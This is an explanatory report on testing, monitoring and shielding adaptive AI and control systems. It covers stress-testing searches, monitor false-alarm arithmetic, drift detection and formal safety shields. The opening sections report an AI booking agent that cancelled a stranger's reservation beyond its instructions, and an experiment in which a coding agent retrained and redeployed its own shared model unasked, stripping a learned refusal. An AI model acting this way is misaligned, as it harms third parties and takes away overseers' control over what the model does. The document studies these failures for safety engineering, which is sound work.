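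Andrew asked for a place in a popular Pilates class, and the agent booked him places months further ahead than the gym allowed. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. The agent cancelled the booking of the person at the top of the list, described this as a test, and reported that Andrew was now third. He asked it to undo the cancellation, but it could not.

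The gym's website displayed limits that the underlying system did not enforce, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the software also never checked whether a cancelled booking belonged to the person cancelling it. Andrew had already used the agent for email, his calendar and restaurant bookings. Those tasks were a poor test of what it would do with a system that let it cancel anyone's reservation, just as low-altitude flights were a poor test of the X-15's probe.

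The Australian government's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency (ASD, 2026) treats the incident as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves a goal through a loophole that conflicts with what the user meant. It recommends that a person review and approve agents' actions, particularly those involving other people's accounts. A confirmation step before any cancellation would have prevented the incident.

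The incident meets two conditions of the three-part test, because Andrew did not ask the agent to remove anyone and the stranger lost a place. It meets the third much less clearly, which is that checking the parts separately would not have revealed the behaviour. An ordinary security test of the booking software would have found the missing ownership check, and a trial of the agent on a mock booking site might have shown that it was ready to experiment on real customers. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent had changed its memory, tools or weights beforehand. The incident is therefore a better example of an agent exceeding its instructions than of harm from adaptation.

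The evidence is also thinner than the amount of coverage suggests. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls it Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, but IBTimes UK notes that no Australian regulator or police force has publicly called it an attack. ASD's notice relies on the ABC report. OECD's incident database entry, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), is largely an AI-generated summary. Some details also changed in the retelling. AUSCERT (2026), a cyber-security organisation, writes that the agent booked weeks rather than months too early, and IBTimes UK says Andrew took first place, although removing one person would move him up only one place.

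The closest thing to a first-hand account was Andrew's blog post, which he has deleted without explaining why. He also declined to talk to the BBC. The story may well be accurate, but it rests mainly on one user's account and the agent's messages to him, and ten articles that repeat it add very little evidence.

Anadolu reports that agents from several AI companies broke into outside systems while pursuing the goals of cyber-security tests. Self-updating did not cause these test-environment incidents, which began to emerge in July 2026.

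### An agent that retrained its own model

The clearest 2026 case of an agent updating itself without instructions comes from a controlled experiment. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September by the security company Irregular, describes a set-up in which one copy of a model powered a coding agent and another copy powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded their weights from the same stored file. Companies that run an open-weights model (one whose weights anyone can download) on their own computers may well reuse it like this to save money.

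The application used a model to translate plain English into kelp, a query language the researchers had invented. At first it got 0% of the test queries right, because kelp could not have been in the model's training data. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the system. They did not mention training or replacing the model, but the agent had access to the weights and training tools and could deploy a new version.

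The agent identified the model as the source of the problem, trained it further and put the new version into service. This altered the shared model and so changed what future copies of the agent would run on. News coverage such as *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) describes this as switching models, which could wrongly suggest that the agent picked a different one.

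Irregular found that agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they completed the whole update less reliably.

Irregular also demonstrated what such an update could do. In one case, the model memorised sensitive information during training and could later reproduce it without access to the source. In another, retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned. These changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model. A test of the kelp application alone would have missed them, and the application's score might have improved.

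The unrequested retraining meets the first two conditions of the test. Nobody specified it, although the researchers gave the agent everything it needed to do it. Its wider effects came from learning and from two programs sharing a model. It did not harm any users or third parties, because the system was a laboratory set-up. The experiment therefore shows one way harm could arise, but it should not be counted as an accident.

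It also exposes a gap in how companies grant permissions. An engineer may have good reasons to let an agent train models and to let it deploy software, but together these permissions allow the agent to replace the model without anyone approving that decision. Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may modify the model, and separately evaluating and approving the result. This works only if the agent cannot change the release gate or bypass it.

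### Why incidents do not give rates

A single well-documented incident can show that a kind of failure is possible. It can also show which check missed the problem, such as the low-altitude flights that cleared the X-15's probe or the user trials that favoured a flattering model. But calculating a failure rate also requires the number of occasions on which nothing went wrong, which is usually unknown. Nobody has published how many bookings OpenClaw agents make, or how many model updates have passed similar checks and turned out well.

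The X-15 is unusual because the number of flights is known, but its one fatal accident is still weak evidence about the risk of adaptive control. One loss in the adaptive aircraft's 65 flights is a rate of 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04% to 8%. The other two aircraft, which had conventional controllers, made 134 flights without a fatal accident. If every flight had been equally dangerous, the programme's only fatal accident would have had a 33% chance (65 in 199) of happening to the adaptive aircraft. The flights also differed, since NASA considered the adaptive system superior for flights outside the atmosphere.

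Inferring rates from reports is even harder because some incidents are more likely to be noticed and publicized than others. People learned of GPT-4o's sycophancy quickly because anyone using ChatGPT could see it. Andrew learned of the cancellation because the agent told him, and he understood its significance because he worked with AI. A shop that gradually grants more refunds may never notice, and if it does, it has little reason to tell anyone.

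Experts disagree about how to interpret agent incidents. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that AI companies have an interest in hyping what their systems can do, and warned against treating every incident as evidence of "rogue AI". Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, replied in the same article that similar behaviour had since appeared in other organisations' tests, including those of the UK's AI Security Institute. The results he cites are good evidence that the behaviour is not one company's invention, but they don't establish how common it is, because both the use of agents and the search for such incidents were growing.

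Incident reports also leave out the harm that adaptation prevents. During the X-15 flights, pilots sometimes didn't notice that electronic components had failed, partly because the controller adjusted its gain to compensate. NASA's review of launch-vehicle records from 1990 to 2002 found that better guidance and control technology might have mitigated more than 40% of the failures that began with some other malfunction. That figure is hypothetical and covers more than adaptive control, but it helps explain why NASA returned to adaptive control for its Space Launch System rocket. The rocket's adaptive component adjusts a conventional fixed-gain controller, and engineers tested it on more than 100 simulated launch trajectories in an F/A-18 before the rocket's first flight.

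## Experiments on tests and monitors

Researchers who work in a simulator, unlike accident investigators, know which runs ended in a crash, so they can measure how many of those runs a test or a monitor would have caught.

### Searching for failures before release

Most random tests cover easy cases. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained programs to drive a simulated car and to keep a simulated humanoid standing, then measured how long it took to find a failure. The median humanoid program fell once in 110,000 attempts. By the 3/n rule from the theory section, testers would need about 330,000 random attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than training took.

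Programs fail much more often early in training, and often in similar ways. Uesato and colleagues used this to search for failures:

1. During training, record each starting condition (such as the shape of the track), how far training had progressed, and whether the attempt failed.
2. Train a second network on these records to predict the chance of failure.
3. Draw a batch of random starting conditions and pick the one where the finished program seems most likely to fail.
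4. Run the finished program from that starting condition.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a new batch until the program fails.

The search needed a median of 5 attempts to find a failure for the car, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 33 attempts instead of 110,000, which cut the time from 77 hours to about 76 minutes, most of it spent training the predictor. A simpler method, rerunning the starting conditions that had caused falls during training, took about 10,000 attempts. It found no falls for one of the five humanoid programs, although that program could still fall.

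Because the search tests hard cases more often than they normally occur, its failures do not directly give a failure rate. Engineers can correct for this by giving those cases less weight. In an invented example, 1% of tracks have a sharp bend, the car crashes on 10% of those and never elsewhere, and half of 1,000 tests use such tracks. The car crashes in 50 tests, or 5%. Sharp bends are 50 times more common in the tests than among all tracks, so each crash counts as a fiftieth of a crash, which gives the correct rate of 0.1%. With a similar correction, Uesato and colleagues could estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three from 15,000 attempts, while random testing needed 510,000.

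The method depends on the finished program failing in the same ways as its earlier versions. Engineers who update adaptive software usually have records from earlier versions, so they could build such a predictor with little effort. But it would be of little use for picking out the conversations in which the refund agent gave away money unasked, because earlier versions had never done so and their records would contain no examples.

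Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used a search that doesn't need earlier failures. They tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft get too close. A reinforcement learner controlled the pilots' other manoeuvres and was trained to cause a near-collision. It received a bonus for succeeding and otherwise a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft. At each step it also received the logarithm of the probability of the manoeuvre it had chosen. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so this part of the reward steered the search towards the most likely accidents.

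The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, and some of these could not have happened with two. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases each one gets conflicting messages from the other two. All three then receive the same instruction and converge at similar heights. This is a good example of Rushby's missing interaction, since the coordination can work for every pair and still fail for three. The 82 two-aircraft encounters without a near-collision are harder to interpret, because the search may have missed one.

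Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and the older system, TCAS, side by side, and rewarded the learner for finding near-collisions that only one of them would have prevented. This method suits a release gate, which is meant to catch what an update makes worse. From 2,700 starting encounters, the search found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and, when they reversed the roles, 39 that happened only with TCAS. The reversal matters because any such search will find some failures of its target. *SEABench* searched for tasks that only the changed agent would fail, but did not run the reverse search.

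These searches work best when the learner receives a signal that it is getting closer to a failure. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, simulated a car approaching a pedestrian and removed the distance between them from the reward. Other reinforcement-learning methods then failed to find a collision in some scenarios, but Go-Explore, an algorithm built for problems with rare rewards, succeeded. Many harms by language-model agents have no obvious equivalent of distance. For example, it is hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether it came close to leaking a password.

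### Testing every checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a learner at one point in its training. Engineers can run the same safety and performance tests on each checkpoint and plot safety against performance. Suppose a coding agent solves 55% of its problems and refuses 95% of malware requests after 50 training steps, but solves 58% and refuses 70% after 200. Testing only the final version would show an unsafe agent. The plot would show that the first 50 steps brought most of the benefit and little of the harm, so the engineers could release the 50-step checkpoint.

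Stopping early doesn't always help. In the self-training experiments with Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, most of the drop in refusals came early, so stopping halfway would have prevented little of it. A sudden collapse like the refund agent's can also happen between two checkpoints.

A checkpoint of a language-model agent has to include its weights, memory and reusable skills, because agents can adapt through all three (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Adaptation of Agentic AI*).

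Small safety tests can also miss real changes. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a failure rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, engineers need about 430 independent tests of each version. Frequent testing increases the risk of false alarms. If engineers compare 20 checkpoints with the original and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% when the errors are independent. A stricter threshold lowers this chance but requires more tests to detect the same change. If engineers choose the checkpoint with the best safety score, they need new test cases to check it, because part of that score is probably luck.

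### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, the new version receives live inputs alongside the old one, but only the old version's outputs take effect. This tests the new version under real conditions at little risk, but it cannot reveal feedback because nobody responds to the new version's outputs.

The clinic from the theory section shows how a shadow run can mislead. The clinic posts a predicted wait of 40 minutes, the true wait is 52, and the retrained model predicts 52, so it has no error in the shadow run. After release, its longer prediction keeps more patients away, the true wait drops to 37.6 minutes, and the prediction is 14.4 minutes too high.

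Shadow running is harder still with agents that hold conversations. Once the new agent's answer differs from the one the customer received, the customer's real reply no longer fits the new agent's conversation, so engineers have to simulate the rest or end the test there.

In a staged release, a small share of users get the new version first, so there is some feedback, but it is weak. If 5% of the clinic's patients see the new prediction and the rest see the old one, the average prediction is 40.6 minutes and the true wait is about 51.3, so the new model is wrong by only 0.7 minutes. At a 50% share the error would be 7.2 minutes. An engineer who plots the error against the share of users can therefore see the trend before full release. The plot is a straight line only if patients respond in proportion to the predictions they see.

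Rare harm takes a long time to show up in a small test. Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations a day, gives the new version 1% of them, and one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong. The test would have to run for 30 days to have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. Someone would still have to recognise the harm, which OpenAI failed to do in its A/B tests of GPT-4o.

Software that keeps learning also learns more slowly in a small trial. In those 30 days, an agent with 1% of the traffic gains experience from 30,000 conversations. After full release, an agent whose copies share one memory would gain the same amount in about seven hours. A habit that needs 50,000 conversations to develop would therefore appear only after the trial, on the first day of full release. Engineers can partly avoid this by limiting how fast the agent may add memories after release. The experiments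 on self-evolving agents took place in laboratories, so they don't show how much harm a staged release would catch.

### Monitors for unfamiliar input

Some problems will get past every pre-release check, so engineers also use monitors while the software runs. A common kind checks for inputs unlike those in the component's training data. An early example for self-driving cars is SelfOracle, which Stocco and Calzana (2019) describe in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*.

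SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a camera image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. Because it was trained only on normal driving, it rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. The researchers fitted a statistical curve to the errors from normal driving and set the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of normal images, such as 5%, should exceed it. They averaged the error over several images so that one odd frame would not set off the alarm.

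Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle in a driving simulator with rain, snow, fog and changing daylight, using three driving networks on three tracks. With the 5% threshold, the best-known version caught 77% of the crashes and road departures (405 of 526). In their introduction, they report this figure alongside a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but their detailed results show 4.6% in normal conditions and 11.9% in altered ones. Only 28% of the alarms in altered conditions were correct. At a stricter threshold, detection fell to 56% and the false-alarm rate in altered conditions fell to 5.2%.

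The alarms could precede the crash by up to six seconds. Stocco and Calzana warn that this lead time may be partly due to their set-up, in which the bad weather built up gradually and was present long before most crashes. A monitor that only detected rain would also have given early warnings.

Recent results for this kind of monitor are weaker. Cheng, Briand and Xie (*EvoEye*, 2026) built a similar one for Apollo, Baidu's complete driving system. It reads the messages between Apollo's modules instead of camera images, so it does not reproduce SelfOracle exactly. They called a moment unsafe if a collision followed within three seconds. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the monitor caught 11% of unsafe moments when cars cut in on a highway and 23% at a busy intersection.

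Cheng and colleagues' own monitor learns from simulated collisions as well as safe driving, and tracks how the messages change over five frames. It caught 49% and 65%. It also gave at least one warning before all 25 highway collisions and 98 of the 99 intersection collisions. The median warning time was 4.2 seconds on the highway and 2.8 seconds at the intersection.

These last figures overstate how well the monitor works. The reported precision implies that it also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 highway runs without a collision and in 26 of the 33 safe runs at the intersection. The runs averaged only about 22 and 11 seconds, but at 20 frames a second the monitor had many chances to raise a false alarm. The median highway warning also came before the three-second window in which an alarm counts as correct, so some of the successful warnings may have been due to chance.

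### Why unfamiliar does not mean harmful

A car can drive safely past a strange-looking building and crash on an ordinary road. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) makes the related criticism that SelfOracle's only connection with the driving network is that both were trained on the same images, so SelfOracle has no information about what the network is about to do.

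Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) ran the clearest test of this in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. They studied a planner that turns camera images into a path for the next three seconds, and counted a plan as a failure if it was more than two metres from the human driver's path on average or led to a collision that the human had avoided. They then scored monitors by the probability that a randomly chosen failure would get a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

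| What the monitor used | Score for planner failures |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity of the camera features | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliarity of the planner's overhead view | 0.53 |
| The planner's internal state, after training on failures | 0.84 |
| Vehicle state, driving command and planned path, after training on failures | 0.90 |

Unfamiliarity was a very poor indicator of whether the plan was bad. Much of the improvement in the lower rows probably comes from training on known failures, which the novelty monitors did not have. Giving the best monitor the planner's internal state as an extra input did not improve it, a useful result for engineers who can't see inside a component they have bought.

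The 0.90 needs some caution, because the monitor sees the planned path and the researchers used that path to define most failures. When they asked instead whether the plan would bring the car within a metre of another road user, the score fell to 0.70. The experiment also used recordings, so the car never drove the planned paths. Unfamiliarity is sometimes useful, though. For a different network, which draws lane maps, it predicted inaccurate maps with scores between 0.64 and 0.73, although a monitor of the maps themselves reached 0.83.

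For the refund agent, a monitor of unfamiliar input would be looking in the wrong place. Its customers ask ordinary questions, and the harm comes from the agent's new answers. A customer who writes in an unusual dialect, on the other hand, might set off the alarm and get perfectly good service. (A later section describes a novelty detector from NASA's F-15 programme.)

### How many alarms are right

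Even an excellent monitor gives mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose one window of operation in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor detects 99% of harmful windows and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million windows:

- 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 99 of them;
- 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are correct. Better detection hardly helps, because catching the one missed harmful window would add just one correct alarm. To make half the alarms correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

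This also explains why laboratory figures can mislead. In SelfOracle's test in altered conditions, nearly 6% of the windows came before a crash or a departure from the road. If only one window in 10,000 did, and the monitor kept its 77% detection rate and the 4.6% false-alarm rate from normal driving, about one alarm in 600 would be correct, compared with 28% in the test. If harmful outputs were equally rare, the *SEABench* monitor that reads a language model's reasoning would raise about 1,400 false alarms for every harmful output it detected.

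Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. With three-second windows, it means 12 false alarms an hour, and drivers would not tolerate a car that handed them control each time. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reports that false alarms from several standard monitors would make drivers take over frequently. But a monitor with the same error rates could be very useful to a shop that can hold a refund for an hour. By reviewing about 1% of its conversations, the shop would find 99% of the harmful ones.

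A second monitor can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the example above, suppose the second monitor has the same accuracy and independent errors, and an alarm counts only if both monitors raise it. That would leave 98 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so roughly half would be right. The second monitor would help much less if heavy rain caused false alarms in both.

Engineers therefore have to choose the monitor and the response together. *Evaluating Architectural Safeguards for Uncertain AI Black-Box Components* (Scheerer, 2023) presents a way to compare combinations before anyone builds them. It models the learning component, its surroundings and the safeguard. In two standard case studies the model gave the same results as specialised simulators, though this doesn't establish that either matches a real system. Shields, which the next section covers, avoid the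 wait for an alarm by checking each action before it takes effect.

### Detecting drift in the outputs

A monitor can check for changes in the component's outputs instead of looking at its inputs. For the refund agent, the obvious thing to count is refunds that nobody requested.

Suppose the agent has 1,000 conversations a day and normally gives 20 such refunds. An alarm set for 34 or more in a day would go off by chance about once a year. If the daily average doubled to 40, the alarm would go off on about 85% of days, but if it rose only to 25, the alarm would take about three weeks on average to go off.

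Engineers can detect small changes sooner by adding up the daily excess. Let xₜ be the number of refunds on day t:

Sₜ = the larger of 0 and (Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 22.5)

The sum tends to fall by 2.5 on a normal day, but it never goes below zero. After the average rises to 25, the sum tends to grow by 2.5 a day. An alarm set to go off when the sum reaches 20 would therefore take about eight days to detect the change, with no more false alarms than the simple daily limit. The calculation assumes that conversations are independent, so a faulty product that makes hundreds of customers complain at once would also set off the alarm.

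The method detects changes only in things that engineers thought to measure, which for GPT-4o did not include flattery. It can also flag harmless changes, since adaptive software is supposed to change, and miss harm that continues without further change. For example, the pricing programs' outputs were steady once they had settled on high prices.

### Monitors that learn

A monitor that never changes will go out of date. If the shop starts selling clothes, refunds will rise for good reasons and the old limit will trigger constant false alarms. Retraining the monitor on recent data can prevent this, but it can also teach the monitor to treat harmful behaviour as normal.

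In an invented example, unrequested refunds start at 2% of conversations and grow by 3% of their current level each week, reaching about 9% after a year. A monitor that sounds an alarm when the rate is 20% higher than last week's will never react, since each weekly rise is only 3%, but one that uses the original 2% as its reference will react in week seven. An autoencoder has the same weakness if engineers retrain it on recent operation, because it learns to reconstruct whatever the system has started doing and the reconstruction error falls.

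To avoid this, the monitor needs evidence of harm that does not come from the system's recent behaviour. Cheng and colleagues' method gets this evidence from simulated collisions. It runs a driving scenario, compares the monitor's warnings with what happened, and looks for more scenarios similar to those where the monitor did badly. After every 20 scenarios, it retrains the monitor on all the data collected so far. A crash counts as harm however often the driving system causes one, so the monitor cannot learn to accept crashes.

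After six hours of this, the monitor caught 56% of unsafe moments on the highway, up from 49%, and 75% at the intersection, up from 65%. It caught 31% of the moments it had previously missed on the highway and 48% of those at the intersection. A monitor retrained for the same time on randomly chosen scenarios caught 14% and 39% of them, so the choice of scenarios helped, especially on the highway. The results show that a monitor can learn from its mistakes, but Apollo did not change during the experiment, so they don't show that a monitor can keep up with a system that is also learning.

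The 2025 fuzzy-logic monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* learns from one case at a time and assesses each case before training on it, so engineers get a continuous record of its accuracy on new cases. But the record is only as reliable as the labels. If the shop labelled each refund by the customer's rating, both the agent and its monitor would learn that refunds are acceptable.

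### Emergence as a fall in entropy

Researchers in organic computing, a field that studies computer systems which organise themselves, have a more general measure. They treat emergence as an increase in order, which they calculate as a fall in entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of components in state i. If eight components are spread evenly over four states, each share is one quarter and the entropy is 2 bits. If all eight are in one state, the entropy is 0. A system that moves from the first arrangement to the second has an emergence of 2 bits. If instead five components gather in one state and one remains in each of the others, the entropy is about 1.55 bits and the emergence about 0.45 bits.

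The measure takes little computation and needs no examples of past failures, but it does not indicate whether the order is harmful. It gives 2 bits for eight drones that all queue at the charger and for eight servers that have all recovered from a fault. Two pricing programs have an entropy of zero whether both charge the monopoly price or both charge the competitive price.

Harmful behaviour can even lower the score. If the refund agent never gives unrequested refunds, its decisions have an entropy of 0. If it starts giving them in half of its conversations, the entropy rises to 1 bit, so the measured order falls.

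The result also depends on which states the engineers choose. For example, eight drones may be spread evenly over a field while their batteries, which used to be spread evenly over four levels, are all nearly empty. The drones show no emergence if the states are positions, but 2 bits of emergence if the states are battery levels.

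## Proofs about constraints on learning components

The entropy measure contains no definition of harm. If engineers can supply one, they can go further than detection and block every action that could lead to a harmful state, without having to predict how a learning component might come to cause the harm. Nobody at the shop foresaw that its agent would give refunds no one had requested, but a limit of 200 euros a day on such refunds would have capped the loss, whatever the agent had learned.

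### How a shield works

A shield is a filter that blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a state defined as unsafe. The standard construction comes from Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. One of their examples is a controller that learns to keep a 100-litre hot-water tank filled while using as little energy as possible. Engineers build its shield in four steps:

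1. State the safety rule. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.
2. Model what the surroundings can do. Between one and two litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and up to one litre flows out. The model leaves out energy use, which the controller has to learn about.
3. Compute the states from which the controller can always keep the rule. Start with every state that doesn't break it, remove each state in which every action could lead out of the set, and repeat until there is nothing left to remove.
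4. During operation, block every action that could lead out of the remaining set.

If W is the set that remains after step 3, the shield's rule in state s is

allowed(s) = all actions a for which every next state that the model permits is in W

Step 3 makes the shield account for overflows that an action could cause later. A tank at 94 litres has not overflowed, but opening the valve could add six litres before the controller may close it again. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

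A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions, or it can check each action the learner chooses and replace only the unsafe ones. Replacement also works for a finished component that engineers cannot modify.

### What the proof covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system never breaks the safety rule, whatever actions the learner chooses, and that the learner always has at least one permitted action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then make the system break the rule, whatever the learner did next.

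The proof holds only if the model includes everything the surroundings can do, the system starts in a safe state, the sensors report that state correctly, and every action passes through the shield.

The proof does not depend on how the learner works, so it remains valid even after updates that make earlier test results obsolete. An agent that stores hundreds of memory entries a day therefore needs no new trials for the property that the shield enforces. Engineers would have to redo the proof only if an update gave the agent new kinds of action or made the model of its surroundings wrong.

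The shield has to stay on after training. When it replaces an unsafe choice, some versions assign the reward from the safe replacement to the unsafe choice. Training then doesn't teach the learner to avoid unsafe choices, and they would be carried out if the shield were removed.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' driving simulation, a shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Computing the shield took two seconds.

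### A robot that must get back to its charger

Suppose a robot moves along a line and uses one unit of battery per time step, even when it stands still. It must never run out of power away from its charger. Computing the safe states reduces this requirement to the rule that the remaining battery must be at least the distance to the charger. A robot with 3 units of battery at a distance of 5 is still running but can no longer get back.

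The robot starts with 10 units at a distance of 6, and its learning component keeps trying to move away.

| Attempted action | Battery afterwards | Distance afterwards | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move away | 9 | 7 | Allows it |
| Move away | 8 | 8 | Allows it |
| Move away | 7 | 9 | Blocks it |

Standing still would leave 7 units at a distance of 8, so the shield blocks that too. The robot can only go back, and it reaches the charger just as its battery runs out. A step towards the charger lowers both the charge and the distance by one, so if the rule holds before the step, it holds afterwards, and the shield always permits this step. This proof applies whether a badly chosen reward, a misleading memory or a faulty update made the robot try to move away.

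The proof does depend on the model. Suppose the robot starts back with 8 units left and 8 steps to go, and a headwind doubles its consumption. After one step it has 6 units left and 7 steps to go, and it stops four steps short of the charger. The shield can detect after the first step that something is wrong, but no action can restore the rule. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the shield stops restricting the learner once the surroundings do something that the model excludes, because the proof does not cover that case. Engineers should therefore have such an observation trigger an alarm or a fallback.

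They can also include the headwind in the model by requiring two units of battery for each step of distance, but this shortens the robot's range. In calm air, a robot with 16 units at a distance of 6 could move away five times under the original rule but only once under the cautious one.

### Two robots and one charger

The proof can also fail when the model of each robot is right but leaves out the other robot. For example, two robots might each have 5 units of charge and be at a distance of 5 from a charger that has room for one. Both obey their shields and arrive with empty batteries, so one has to wait without power. Each robot would have been safe alone. This is Rushby's missing interaction, since both proofs depend on the charger being free.

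If charging takes ten steps, each robot could keep ten extra units in case it has to wait. That would make the pair safe, but each robot would have to turn back five steps earlier, even when the charger is free.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows how to avoid some of this loss. In its smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. A central shield can permit the other three combinations. If each agent instead has its own shield, which must ensure safety whatever the other agent does, both shields can permit only 0. But if one agent commits to choosing 0, the other can safely choose 1. Similarly, one robot could promise to stay away from the charger during certain hours, and the other could rely on that promise.

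Such promises can become circular, with each agent's safety depending on the other's. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) avoids this by ordering the agents so that each relies only on those before it. Adalat and colleagues instead check the whole set of promises together. Their agents then learn which of several approved sets earns the most reward, so the learning stays within what the proofs cover.

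### When some risk is unavoidable

Often no action is completely safe. A classical shield blocks any action that has any chance of leading to harm, which may be most actions, according to Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. Engineers can instead accept a small risk at each step, but these risks add up. Heck and colleagues point out that the usual probabilistic shields, which judge each action separately, do not guarantee any limit on the total risk.

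They also prove that any shield that enforces such a limit will interfere with some learners that would have kept to it anyway. In a simplified version of their example, a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe exit and an exit that always causes harm, and the highest acceptable risk is 50%. A robot that would take the harmful exit in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but one that would take it in both causes harm every time. The shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the other room, so to enforce the limit it has to block the harmful exit in at least one room. It then interferes with a robot that would have taken the harmful exit only in that room, and so was within the limit. Engineers therefore have to decide beforehand where to allow the risk.

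### Limits on average harm

Constrained reinforcement learning puts a limit on harm into the training itself. The learner looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where R is the expected reward, C is the expected cost (a measure of harm) and d is the limit. The usual method combines them into one score:

R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ sets how heavily harm counts against reward. Training raises λ when the average cost is above the limit d and lowers it, but never below zero, when the average cost is below d. Suppose d is 1, one policy has a reward of 10 and a cost of 2, and a safer one has a reward of 7 and a cost of 0.5. The learner selects the riskier policy until λ rises above 2.

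This method needs no model of the surroundings, and it reduces performance relatively little because the learner can use its whole allowance of harm. But a limit on an average permits single disasters. If a shop allows an average loss of 1 euro per conversation, an agent that loses nothing in 9,999 conversations and 10,000 euros in the next one meets the limit exactly. A limit of zero would in principle exclude the disaster, but training estimates the average from samples, which may contain no disasters. The multiplier also rises only after harm appears in the data.

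Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, accept that such methods often work well, but say that they cannot provably guarantee safety at any given time. The same objection applies to the guarantees of some methods called shields. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) filters individual actions, but its theory concerns bounds on the average cost rate.

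### A fallback that takes over in time

In runtime assurance, a monitor hands control to a simpler, trusted program when the learning component gets too close to danger. Engineers need to check only this fallback program and the rule for switching to it, not the learner. Scheerer lists a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, among the safeguards for AI components. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Online Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) also uses a backup controller to override a learned one.

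The switch has to happen while the fallback can still recover. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, describe a train that must stop before a certain point. Let v be its speed, A its acceleration, B its braking rate and T the longest time between two checks. The learner may accelerate only if the remaining track is at least

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

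The first two terms are the distance the train covers before the next check, and the last is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second, A and B are both 1 metre per second squared, and checks happen every second. The learner then needs 241 metres of track, although the train could stop within 200 metres if it braked at once. If the monitor let the learner accelerate with 201 metres left, a second later the train would have 180.5 metres of track left but need 220.5 to stop.

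The price is that the train sometimes brakes when a good driver would not have had to. False alarms add to this cost if the switch depends on an unreliable monitor instead of a measured distance. Runtime assurance also needs a safe state that the fallback can reach. A train can stop, and a refund agent can leave a payment for a person to decide, but no fallback can retrieve an email that an agent has already sent. (The next section covers a related safeguard, the floating limiter on NASA's F-15, and Lyapunov bounds, which limit how far a system's errors can grow.)

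### Shields that learn

A fixed shield for the train must be designed for the worst track it might meet. Feng and colleagues' adaptive shield measures the slope while the train runs and permits more as its estimates improve. Because the measurements are noisy, each new estimate has a small chance of being wrong and uses up part of a total error budget, ε. Once the budget is gone, the shield keeps its last estimates. Feng and colleagues prove that the system stays safe for ever with probability at least 1 − ε, provided the surroundings fit the model.

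The learner can decide when to use the budget, but it never receives the measured values. If it did, it could pick the measurements that happened to make the shield more permissive, much as engineers who choose the best of many noisy scores end up with errors in their favour.

Feng and colleagues compared average returns, a measure of performance, with and without shields. Each task has its own scale.

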